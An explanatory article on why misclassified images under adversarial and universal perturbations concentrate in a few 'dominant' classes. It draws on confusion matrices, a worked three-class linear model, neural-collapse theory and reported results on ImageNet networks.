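# Which Classes Absorb Misclassified Inputs in Image Classifiers

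## What it means for one class to receive most of the errors

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, which doesn't show which wrong labels it gives. Under certain disturbances, most of the images that change label end up in one class or a few, whatever they originally showed. With ten labels, a misclassified cat could receive any of the nine others, so one might expect errors to be spread among them, perhaps with some preference for lookalikes such as dogs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) first reported this concentration of errors for image classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations*.

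Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each sort the same 500 images, 100 from each of five classes. Both label every image correctly until someone adds a disturbance to the images. The invented counts below show their predictions after the disturbance, with true classes in rows and predicted classes in columns, a layout called a confusion matrix.

| Classifier and true class | cat | dog | bird | ship | truck | Lost |
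|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cat | 30 | 40 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 70 |
| A: dog | 30 | 45 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 55 |
| A: bird | 15 | 12 | 50 | 14 | 9 | 50 |
| A: ship | 5 | 4 | 11 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| A: truck | 5 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| **A: errors received** | 55 | 60 | 44 | 49 | 42 | 250 |
| B: cat | 30 | 8 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| B: dog | 7 | 40 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| B: bird | 2 | 1 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
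| B: ship | 2 | 1 | 62 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| B: truck | 2 | 1 | 30 | 12 | 55 | 45 |
| **B: errors received** | 13 | 11 | 200 | 16 | 10 | 250 |

Each classifier now gets 250 images right, so both have 50% accuracy. A's errors are spread fairly evenly across the columns, with between 42 and 60 in each. B puts 200 of its 250 errors in the bird column.

### Scores, margins and regions

For each input, the network computes a score, or logit, for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the highest score minus the score of another chosen class. If a picture scores 7.1 for cat, 6.8 for dog and 2.0 for ship, cat has a margin of 0.3 over dog and 5.1 over ship.

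A margin in this sense is a gap between outputs. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls it the "logit margin" to distinguish it from the distance between an input and the nearest point where its label changes. Ranking images by gap and by distance can give different orders, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model "margin-consistent" only if the orders match. In other models, an image with a large gap can be closer to a change of label than an image with a small gap, because its gap shrinks faster as the pixels change.

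We can measure distances between images because each image is a list of pixel values, and therefore a point in a space with one dimension per value. A class's decision region is the set of all points that receive its label, a definition also given in the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). The decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest score, so the margin between them is zero. Even a two-layer network can produce a region made of several separate pieces. How much of the space "bird" occupies depends on the whole region, while the distance from one photograph of a cat to "bird" depends only on the nearest part of the boundary. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) also distinguishes the global shape of a region from the boundary near a given image.

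### Perturbations and fooling rates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the predicted class. Its size is measured with a norm, which summarizes the overall magnitude of the pixel changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses a stricter definition that counts only the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The DeepFool algorithm searches for the nearest decision boundary. It treats the boundaries around an image as flat, steps to the closest one, and repeats from the new position until the label changes. Because the search is greedy, it tends to find very small perturbations but is not guaranteed to find the smallest.

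DeepFool is an untargeted attack, so it succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, treats targeted and untargeted attacks as different optimisation problems. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class beforehand and looks for the smallest perturbation that raises its score above all the others by a set amount. In an untargeted attack, the attacker fixes the size of the perturbation and maximises the loss on the correct label, which training tries to minimise. An attack targeted at "bird" would explain the full bird column for B, but the attack on B was untargeted, so the column needs another explanation.

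Success rates can obscure this difference. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel in images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran a targeted attack toward each of the nine wrong classes and counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked. Across three networks, the average image could be pushed into between 1.7 and 2.3 other classes. Such results show which classes an image can be pushed into, but not which of them an untargeted search would have reached.

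Both kinds of attack can use a separate perturbation for each image or one perturbation for all images. A universal perturbation is a fixed perturbation that changes the predicted class of most inputs it is added to. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that the only technical difference from an ordinary adversarial perturbation is the reuse of a single vector for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require that the perturbation's norm stay below a chosen limit and that the probability of changing a natural image's label reach a chosen level.

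The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose label changes. For A and B it is 50%, the same as the error rate, but only because both classifiers made no mistakes beforehand. Pushing an already misclassified image across the nearest boundary may correct it, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, which raises the fooling rate but removes an error. A high fooling rate also reveals little about which classes the inputs move to. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) tested an earlier method for making universal perturbations that push images toward a chosen class, using a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For one target class, the perturbation changed the label of 92.40% of the images but moved only 24.27% to the target.

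### Attractor classes and dominant classes

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), put numbers on the idea of a preferred destination. They worked with a classifier of spoken commands, but nothing in their definitions depends on sound, and the definitions carry over to images unchanged. Write f(x) for the class predicted for input x, v for a universal perturbation and k for the number of classes. Then:

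- p_j is the probability that f(x + v) = j, among inputs with f(x) ≠ j.
- t_ij is the probability that f(x + v) = j, among inputs with f(x) = i.

So p_j pools everything that could move into class j, and t_ij follows the traffic from one class to another. (In describing t_ij, Vadillo and colleagues refer to the true class i, whereas their formula uses the class predicted before the perturbation. For inputs that the classifier first labelled correctly, as in the table, the two readings agree.)

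Class a is an attractor class for class i if t_ia reaches a threshold that the researcher sets above 1/(k−1), the proportion each wrong class would get if the misclassified inputs were spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Class b is a dominant class if p_b reaches a threshold that is also above 1/(k−1). Alternatively, b is dominant if it is an attractor for a large enough proportion of the other classes, again more than 1/(k−1). In the twelve-class study that uses these definitions, every threshold was one third, well above the 1/11 that an even spread would give.

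With five classes, the floor is one quarter, so a threshold of one third is still stricter. In B, the probability of moving to "bird" is 0.58 for cats, 0.50 for dogs, 0.62 for ships and 0.30 for trucks. "Bird" is therefore an attractor for cats, dogs and ships, but falls just short for trucks, which would meet a threshold of 0.26. Of the 400 images that did not start as birds, 200 ended as birds, so p_bird is 0.50 and "bird" is dominant by either test.

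A has an attractor but no dominant class. Forty of its 100 cats were classified as dogs, enough to make "dog" an attractor for "cat", but p_dog is only 60/400, or 0.15, and "dog" attracts no other class. The two tests for dominance can also disagree. If a class received 34% of the images from each of two other classes and none from the remaining two, it would attract half of the other classes, but its p_j would be only 0.17.

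The choice of denominator matters more than it may seem. Ye and colleagues use a different quantity, the dominance ratio, which is the share of all predictions that fall in the most frequent class or classes. A further option is to count errors alone. The same columns then look like this:

| Measure | "Dog" in A | "Bird" in B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 60/250 = 24% | 200/250 = 80% |
| p_j | 60/400 = 15% | 200/400 = 50% |
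| Share of all predictions | 105/500 = 21% | 295/500 = 59% |

A class's share of all predictions counts both the images misclassified into it and its own images that are classified correctly. By that measure the leading class in A is "ship", with 109 predictions, even though "dog" receives more errors. The problem nearly disappears on ImageNet, where each class would normally account for about 0.1% of the predictions. Ye and colleagues found that 93% of one network's predictions fell in a single class after their perturbation, so nearly all of those predictions were errors.

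p_j mixes the direction of the errors with the strength of the perturbation. If a weak perturbation caused 20% of the cats, dogs, ships and trucks to be misclassified, all as "bird", p_bird would be 0.20 and there would be no dominant class, even though "bird" had received all the errors. Real fooling rates are low enough for this to matter. In the speech experiments, perturbations made without any restriction caused an average of 41.68% of the inputs outside the dominant classes to be misclassified, so a class that received every error would on average reach a p_j of only about 0.42. Vadillo and colleagues' frequency charts use the share of errors instead. That share is also the natural measure for a looser definition of a dominant class as any class that receives a disproportionate share of the inputs misclassified under a given disturbance, universal or not.

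### Losing inputs and receiving them

The rows of a confusion matrix show which classes lose inputs, and the columns show which classes receive them. In B, "cat" and "ship" lose the most, 70 images each, but receive 13 and 16, while "bird" loses 5 and receives 200. In A, "cat" ranks near the top in both, with 70 lost and 55 received. With only two classes, each receives what the other loses, but with three or more, the ranking of classes by inputs lost does not determine their ranking by inputs received.

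Much work on uneven errors considers only the rows of the confusion matrix. This research, often called robust fairness, examines why attacks break some classes much more easily than others. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of them and "automobile" the strongest in 10. An image's score is based on how far the probability of its true class exceeds that of the most probable other class, and it is zero when another class is ahead. The paper then averages these scores by true class. The calculation uses the other class's probability but not its identity, so a low score for "cat" is compatible with cats being misclassified as dogs, as frogs, or as a mix of many classes.

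*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports both which image classes lose inputs and which receive them. Under attack, a network that had gone through adversarial training (training on perturbed images) still recognised 71.9% of the ships but only 21.2% of the cats. The confusion matrix shows that, under an untargeted attack, misclassification was most common among "cat", "dog", "bird", "deer" and "frog". A class in such a group can lose the most inputs without any one class in the group receiving most of them.

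How many of its own inputs a class loses is not independent of how many errors it receives. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that fooling rates on ImageNet vary widely between classes, and that some classes are inherently harder to misclassify. One way a class can resist a universal perturbation is by being its destination, since a perturbation that pushes inputs towards "bird" leaves images of birds correctly classified. Vadillo and colleagues observed this in audio. Under one of their perturbations, the spoken command "left" received more than 90% of the errors and lost practically none of its own recordings, while "no" lost 67% of its recordings and received practically no errors. Finding out whether the resistant ImageNet classes were also destinations requires the columns of the confusion matrix, because fooling rates only measure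 how many inputs each class loses.

### Three proposed explanations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, studying universal perturbations of images, suggested that dominant classes occupy large regions of the input space, so most images can easily be pushed into them. Vadillo and colleagues proposed from their speech experiments that networks are more sensitive to some classes than to others. In their account, a perturbation of fixed size can raise the scores of these classes further above their rivals' because the network reacts more strongly to the patterns it associates with them. Extending earlier findings on images, they also proposed that the decision boundaries near many different inputs share a small set of directions, and that these directions lead mainly into the dominant classes.

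## What a three-class linear model predicts

A linear classifier with three classes is simple enough to work out by hand, and it shows how one class can come to receive more misclassified inputs than the others. It also shows how distinct the size of a class's region is from the network's sensitivity to that class.

In a linear classifier, each class c has a list of weights w_c, one per input value, and a constant b_c called the offset. The class score for an input x is w_c·x + b_c, where w_c·x is the sum of each weight multiplied by its matching input value.

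Suppose each input has two values, so we can draw it as a point on a plane. Let the three weight vectors be arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart, and let every offset be zero. In coordinates, w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the inputs x_1, x_2 and x_3 lie at the tips of w_1, w_2 and w_3. Each input scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other two, so its margin over each of them is 1.5.

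### When a perturbation changes the label

Adding a perturbation v to an input raises the score of class c by w_c·v and the score of a rival k by w_k·v. Class c therefore gains (w_c − w_k)·v on the rival. The perturbed input lands in class c if this gain is larger than the lead that k had to begin with, and if the same is true of every other rival:

(w_c − w_k)·v > (score of k at x) − (score of c at x), for every k other than c.

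The right-hand side is the input's margin for k over c, which is negative if c was already ahead of k. The left-hand side doesn't contain x, so in a linear model a given perturbation helps class c by the same amount on every input.

Dividing the margin by the length of w_c − w_k gives the distance from the input to the boundary between the two classes. Here that is 1.5/1.73, or about 0.87. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* limits the largest change to any one pixel, so it divides the margin by the sum of the absolute differences between the weights instead.

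A single perturbation v that sends both x_2 and x_3 into class 1 must satisfy (w_1 − w_2)·v > 1.5 and (w_1 − w_3)·v > 1.5. The three weight vectors add up to zero, so adding the two conditions gives 3w_1·v > 3, or w_1·v > 1. No vector of length 1.0 or less can do this, but any vector in the direction of w_1 that is longer than 1.0 satisfies both conditions. The threshold is therefore 1.0, and by symmetry it is the same for classes 2 and 3.

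Even in this symmetric model, a perturbation that changes two labels always sends both inputs to the same class. Moving any input into class 1 requires v to raise class 1's score relative to class 2's, and moving any input into class 2 requires the opposite, so one perturbation can't do both. The same argument covers the other pairs of classes. A single universal perturbation can therefore concentrate the errors in one class, but because symmetry makes every class equally easy to reach, nothing in the classifier determines which class that is.

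### A larger weight and a larger offset

There are two simple ways to shorten the step needed to reach class 1. One is to double w_1 without moving the inputs. The model still labels all three correctly, but class 1's score now changes twice as fast as before when the input moves. At x_2, class 1's score falls from −0.5 to −1, so the margin that v has to overcome grows from 1.5 to 2. But a step of length 1 along the original w_1 now raises class 1's score relative to each rival by 2.5 instead of 1.5. Because this gain grows by more than the margin, the required length drops to 2/2.5 = 0.80.

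Classes 2 and 3 become harder to reach, because x_1's highest class score now exceeds its scores for both by 2.5. The shortest perturbation that sends both x_1 and x_3 into class 2 is about (−0.70, 0.87), with length 1.11.

The other way is to restore w_1 to its original length and set b_1 to 0.5. The model again labels all three inputs correctly. A perturbation raises class 1's score by the same amount as in the original model, but that score starts 0.5 higher, so x_2 and x_3 lead class 1 by only 1 instead of 1.5. The required length for class 1 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and for class 2 it is now 1.20, with v at about (−0.83, 0.87).

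| | Symmetric model | w_1 doubled | b_1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length needed to send both other inputs into class 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Length needed for class 2 or class 3 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Largest gain of class 1 on the average of its rivals, for v of length 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The same gain for class 2 or class 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Label of a blank input (all values zero) | three-way tie | three-way tie | class 1 |
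| Class 1's share of directions at distance 1 from the origin | 33.3% | 39.4% | 42.7% |
| The same share at distance 10 | 33.3% | 39.4% | 34.3% |
| The same share very far away | 33.3% | 39.4% | 33.3% |

In both altered models, as in the symmetric one, a perturbation that changes two labels sends both inputs to the same class. If perturbations are limited to length 0.9, an attacker can change two labels only by sending both inputs to class 1, even without choosing class 1 as a target. A small asymmetry is enough to cause this. If w_1 is only 10% longer than the others, the required lengths are about 0.97 for class 1 and 1.02 for classes 2 and 3, so under a limit of 0.99 both inputs can still be sent only to class 1.

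The gains in the table measure class sensitivity. Doubling w_1 raises the gain most for class 1, while changing the offset has no effect on the gains. Knowing only that errors collected in class 1 isn't enough to tell which change was responsible.

A blank input can separate the two causes. All its values are zero, so each class score equals the class's offset. With b_1 = 0.5, the model assigns the blank input to class 1, while with the doubled weight all three classes tie. The test depends on which input counts as zero. If we measure inputs from another point m, w_c·m becomes part of class c's offset, and a longer weight vector can look like a larger offset. Many image classifiers subtract the average pixel values before processing a picture, so a vector of zeros represents an average-coloured picture rather than a black one.

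Doubling w_1 and adding the offset also change the decision regions differently. Doubling w_1 turns class 1's two boundaries away from w_1, which widens its wedge from 120 degrees to about 142. Class 1's share of all directions rises from 33% to about 39%, and this share is the same at every distance because the wedge still starts at the origin. The offset slides the boundaries without turning them, so the wedge keeps its 120-degree angle, but its tip moves a third of a unit from the origin in the direction opposite w_1. Every point close to the origin then belongs to class 1, and class 1's share approaches a third as distance from the origin grows.

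Making the model more sensitive to class 1 also enlarged class 1's region, so finding that a dominant class has a large region wouldn't rule out sensitivity as the cause. But an offset alone can produce a large region, with no change in sensitivity. The region's size also depends on the distance at which we measure it. The offset gives class 1 a larger share than the doubled weight does at distance 1, but a smaller share at distance 10. Similarly, the results of tests that feed random noise to a network depend on the size and type of the noise.

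The size of a class's region also poorly predicts its share of errors. With the doubled weight, class 1 covers 39% of directions but receives every error under the shortest perturbation that changes two labels. The attacker needs only the class that takes the smallest perturbation to reach, even if another class would take one only slightly larger.

### Neural collapse

Researchers have measured something similar to the symmetric model in deep image classifiers, whose last layer is itself a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called the last-layer features. The last layer computes each class score from them, using one weight vector and one offset per class.

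Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three common designs on seven image datasets, with equally many training pictures in every class. They kept training after the networks labeled nearly all of the training pictures correctly. As training continued, the features of pictures from the same class drew together around their average, the class mean. Measured from the overall average, the class means approached equal lengths, with the angles between them equal and as wide as possible. The weight vectors approached the same arrangement, apart from a common scale, and the network came to assign each picture to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues called this process neural collapse.

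With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C−1). For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, as in the example. For ten classes it is about 96 degrees, and for 1,000 it is just over 90 degrees.

Papyan and colleagues also studied a simplified model in which each picture's features are a class mean of length at most 1 plus a little random noise. They showed that as the noise shrinks, the probability of error falls fastest if the means form this symmetric arrangement, and that weights equal to the means with zero offsets are then an optimal classifier. The arrangement helps because, when noise is small, nearly all errors come from the input closest to a boundary. In the symmetric three-class model, every input is 0.87 from its nearest boundary. Doubling w_1 leaves x_2 and x_3 0.76 from their boundary with class 1, and setting b_1 = 0.5 instead leaves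 them 0.58 from it.

If the symmetry were perfect, no class would have a larger region in feature space, a more sensitive score or a higher offset than any other. Papyan and colleagues conclude that there would be "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes than any other two". No class would be dominant across attacks. One perturbation could still push most images into one class, as in the three-class model, but another of the same size in feature space could push them into any other class as effectively.

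Errors that keep landing in the same class are better evidence of asymmetry than a high share of errors in one class under a single universal perturbation, which a symmetric classifier can also produce. Ye and colleagues attacked nine ImageNet networks using a method that draws on neural collapse, and three of the networks had the same most frequent class, brain coral. With 1,000 classes, that would be very unlikely under perfect symmetry.

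Real networks only approach the symmetric arrangement. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of neural collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards. Papyan and colleagues also measured the clustering on training pictures, and new pictures can lie well away from the class means. At the end of training, their three ImageNet networks labelled only 50% to 64% of the test pictures correctly. If the features of misclassified pictures lean toward particular classes, the spread of errors can still be uneven even when the regions have identical shapes.

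### Unequal class frequencies

Theorists have worked out in detail how the symmetry fails when some classes have more training pictures than others. They usually replace all the layers before the last with features that can take any value, subject to a penalty or limit on their size. They then solve for the weights and features that training would ideally reach.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021) proved in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* that the symmetric arrangement is the best solution of such a model on balanced data. With unequal classes, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together. They become identical once the ratio of common to rare pictures passes a finite threshold, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. Their model has no offsets, so classes with identical weights get identical scores on every input.

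To test the prediction, Fang and colleagues trained the network VGG13 on subsets of CIFAR-10 with seven common classes of 5,000 pictures each and three rare ones. The rare classes' weight vectors became parallel at close to the predicted ratio. *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* (2022) traces the collapse to an imbalance between the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. Each picture pulls its own class's weight vector toward its features and pushes the other classes' vectors away, so a rare class's vector is pushed much more often than it is pulled.

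For the question of dominant classes, the lengths of the weight vectors matter more than the angles between the rare ones. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, solved the case where the penalty on large weights and features shrinks toward zero. In their solution every training picture has the same margin over every wrong class, however unequal the class sizes. The common classes nonetheless have longer weight vectors and shorter features. If half of ten classes are common and half are rare, their formulas give these ratios:

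| Training pictures per common class, relative to a rare one | Weight length, common relative to rare | Feature length, common relative to rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.34 |

In this solution, adding the mean feature vector of class c to any input's features raises c's score, relative to each rival, by exactly the margin that all training pictures share. This brings every training picture from the other classes to a tie with c. No shorter vector does this, so the smallest change that sends everything into a class is as long as that class's mean feature vector. If a common class has ten times as many pictures as a rare one, the change needed to reach it is only 0.59 times as long, and with a hundred times as many, 0.34 times. These results follow from the formulas rather than from an experiment with perturbations, and they concern changes to the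 features, not to the pixels.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared their solution with two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, trained on unbalanced versions of three image datasets. During training, the weights and features moved closer to the predicted arrangement, which they fitted better than the symmetric one. The ratio of weight lengths was also close to the prediction. The weights fitted better than the features, and the networks approached the predicted arrangement more slowly when the classes were more unbalanced.

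Fang and colleagues find that rare classes become indistinguishable past a finite threshold, while Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this minority collapse doesn't happen at any finite ratio if the penalty is small enough. The size of the penalty seems to explain the difference. For networks made only of linear layers, *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) gives a threshold that depends on both the penalty and the number of pictures in the class. Past the threshold, the rare class's weight vector shrinks to zero, so changing the features can't change that class's score. Before the threshold, larger classes again have longer weight vectors and shorter feature vectors.

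Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, required the features to be zero or positive, as they are in many real networks. The class means are then at right angles to one another, with lengths that depend on how many training pictures each class has. They also cite earlier work that explains poor accuracy on rare classes by the longer weight vectors of common classes, which push the boundary toward the rare class and leave it a smaller volume of feature space. This is the link between sensitivity and region size from the three-class example, with training frequency as the cause.

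However, unequal frequencies can't fully explain dominant classes. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training pictures in every class, so if a network trained on all of it has a dominant class, something other than frequency must be the cause. Some kinds of picture may be easier to recognise or more alike than others.

### Where deep networks differ

The theory of neural collapse describes how scores depend on features but not how features depend on pixels. Models that treat features as free variables don't include images at all. Even if the last layer's weight vectors have equal lengths and two classes are equally far from all their boundaries in feature space, a small change to the pixels might move the features a long way toward one class and hardly at all toward the other.

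The same pixel perturbation also affects different images differently. Close to one image, a deep network behaves much like a linear classifier, but its effective weights change from image to image. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* compares two attacks on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. The first treated the network as linear around each image and pushed the predicted class's score down relative to the average of the others. It succeeded on 96% of the images. The second computed the perturbations from a single linear model, made by removing the network's nonlinear steps, and succeeded on 46%. Random perturbations changed only 8% to 10% of the labels, so the single linear model captured much, but not all, of the network's behaviour.

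The same researchers tested how flat the boundaries were in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They fitted a flat surface to points on the boundary between each pair of classes. The fit was close for 38 of 81 boundaries, but for none after adversarial training. A linear model is therefore a better guide to some pairs of classes than to others, and a poor guide to networks trained to resist attacks.

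Linearity also builds in one of the three proposed explanations, shared directions. The boundary between two classes in a linear model has the same orientation everywhere, so the same directions lead into a class from every input. A deep network could be very sensitive to "bird" near every image and still need a different perturbation for each one. Separate attacks on each image might then send most images to "bird", even though no single perturbation would. The three-class model can't show whether sensitivity is enough without shared directions, because its inputs always share them.

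## Where images go when one perturbation is added to all of them

In the symmetric three-class model, a single perturbation could send every input into one class even though the classifier treated all classes alike. Experiments on deep image classifiers show a similar effect, but the way the attacker makes the perturbation affects how strongly the images concentrate in one class, and sometimes which class that is.

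### Building the perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build a universal perturbation out of many small steps, each computed for one image. They start with a perturbation v of zero and go through a set of images in turn:

1. Add v to the image. If the network's label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. If the label is still the original one, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes the perturbed image across a decision boundary.
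3. Add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the closest vector within the limit.

They repeat this over the whole set until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images. Step 2 crosses the nearest boundary, so nobody specifies a target class. The method looks for a universal perturbation within the limit, not necessarily the smallest one.

In the symmetric three-class model, such steps can come to favour one class. Input x_2 lies 0.87 from its boundaries with class 1 and class 3. If the first step moves it into class 1, adding that step to x_3 leaves x_3 only 0.43 from class 1 but 1.30 from class 2, so its smallest step also leads into class 1. The final perturbation has length 1.15, although 1.0 would have been enough. If the method had started by moving x_1 into class 2, x_3 would have moved into class 2 as well. In a deep network, earlier steps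 probably influence later ones less consistently, because the same step moves different images towards a class by different amounts.

For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 images not used to build it. They attacked six networks: CaffeNet, VGG-F, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. When no pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. When they instead limited the perturbation's length as a vector to 2,000 (an average image's is about 50,000), the rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%. A random vector of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

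A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on unseen images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this by saying that decision boundaries near different images have directions in common. Perturbations also transfer between networks. The one built for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks. These percentages do not show whether the second network assigns the images to the same classes as the first.

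### A graph of destinations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one point per class. An arrow runs from class i to class j if the perturbation moves most images of class i into class j, which makes j an attractor for i at a threshold of one half.

The graph falls into separate components, and in each of them most arrows lead to a single label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called these the dominant labels. The separation is unremarkable, since an arrow shows where the majority of a class's images went and each class can therefore have at most one outgoing arrow. The shape of the components is more informative, because many classes have arrows directly to the same label. If images had mostly moved to similar-looking classes, one would expect chains and small clusters, with one breed of dog leading to another. The graph can't show what share of all images each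 dominant label received, because a class has no outgoing arrow when no single label received most of its images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conjectured that the dominant labels "occupy large regions in the image space", but they didn't measure the size of any region. Classes with more sensitive scores could produce the same graph.

Later papers sometimes overstate the finding. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* cites it for the claim that untargeted universal perturbations generally push most examples "towards a single common target", but the GoogLeNet graph has several dominant labels.

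A small replication had more mixed results. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Waris Radji attacked a VGG-11 network that sorts VOC2012 photographs into 20 classes. He built the perturbation from 1,000 images and reached a fooling rate of 56% on them, short of his goal of 80%. In his graph, where each arrow is weighted by the number of images that changed label, some labels stand out as destinations. But images also tended to stay within their broad category; cats and dogs, for example, were closely linked. Radji does not report how many errors the leading labels received. The photographs often contain several objects, but he accepted only one label per photograph, so some of the new labels may name another object in the picture.

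### How concentrated the predictions are

Later papers counted how many images went to each class. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared five universal attacks on VGG19, and *FG-UAP* provides figures for a sixth. The last three columns below show the share of all predictions that fell in the most frequent class, the three most frequent, and the five most frequent. A single class usually receives 0.1%.

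| Attack on VGG19 | Fooling rate | Top class | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 77.8% | 15.7% | 30.8% | 35.0% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TUAP | 95.0% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| *Dominant Patterns* | 97.5% | 92.9% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| *FG-UAP* | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

Under the original method, the top class received about a fifth of the images that changed label. That is more than 150 times an even share, but far below the one third that Vadillo and colleagues required of p_j in their speech experiments. Newer attacks produced the near-total concentration in the last three rows.

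A higher fooling rate doesn't necessarily mean more concentration. GAP and NAG, which each train a second network to generate perturbations, changed more labels than the original method but concentrated them less. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues write in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* that NAG's training rewards perturbations that produce different features inside the network when added to the same image. This may explain NAG's very low figure of 1.6%. *Dominant Patterns* doesn't state whether that figure comes from one perturbation or a pool of them. If it comes from a pool, each perturbation could have its own dominant class and the total could still look evenly spread.

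The attack in *Dominant Patterns* searches for a perturbation that makes the network's output for a perturbed image resemble its output for the perturbation alone, so complete success would give every image the same label. The share of images that took the perturbation's own class depended on how Ye, Qin and colleagues measured resemblance. It was 92.9% when they used the angle between the two lists of class scores, 30.4% with the ordinary distance between the lists, and 9.2% with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which treats the lists as probabilities.

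*FG-UAP* is better evidence that images can concentrate in one class even when the attack does not aim for that. Its attack turns each image's last-layer features away from their original direction, and its objective does not reward sending different images to the same class. Yet a single perturbation sent most images to one class on eight of nine ImageNet networks. The paper identifies the classes by number, and the names below come from the standard ImageNet list.

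| Network | Most frequent class | Top class | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | pillow | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | brain coral | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| VGG16 | brain coral | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG19 | brain coral | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| ResNet50 | bubble | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet152 | theater curtain | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | spider web | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
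| DeiT-S | strainer | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | umbrella | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

The three DeiT networks are vision transformers, which use self-attention where the other six networks use convolutional filters. They were fooled somewhat less often, with fooling rates of 83% to 93% compared with 92% to 98% for the others, but their errors were no less concentrated. On DeiT-B, 85.6% of the labels changed and 79.3% of all predictions fell in one class. AlexNet was the exception, with a fooling rate of 97.8% but only about a third of its predictions in the top class.

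### The label of the perturbation alone

On all nine networks, the most frequent class for perturbed images was also the class the network assigned to the perturbation alone. The linear model suggests a reason. In that model, a perturbed image's score for class c is the perturbation's score for c plus w_c·x, the image's contribution. If the perturbation separates the class scores by more than the images do, the model assigns almost every perturbed image to the perturbation's class.

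This doesn't reveal whether a high offset or a sensitive score put that class first, because both raise its score for the perturbation alone.

In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues ran 10,000 test images through VGG19 and, at each layer, compared the network's response to the perturbed image with its responses to the original image and to the perturbation alone. In the early layers, the response to the perturbed image resembled the response to the original. Deeper in the network, but before the final layers that assign the classes, it came to resemble the response to the perturbation.

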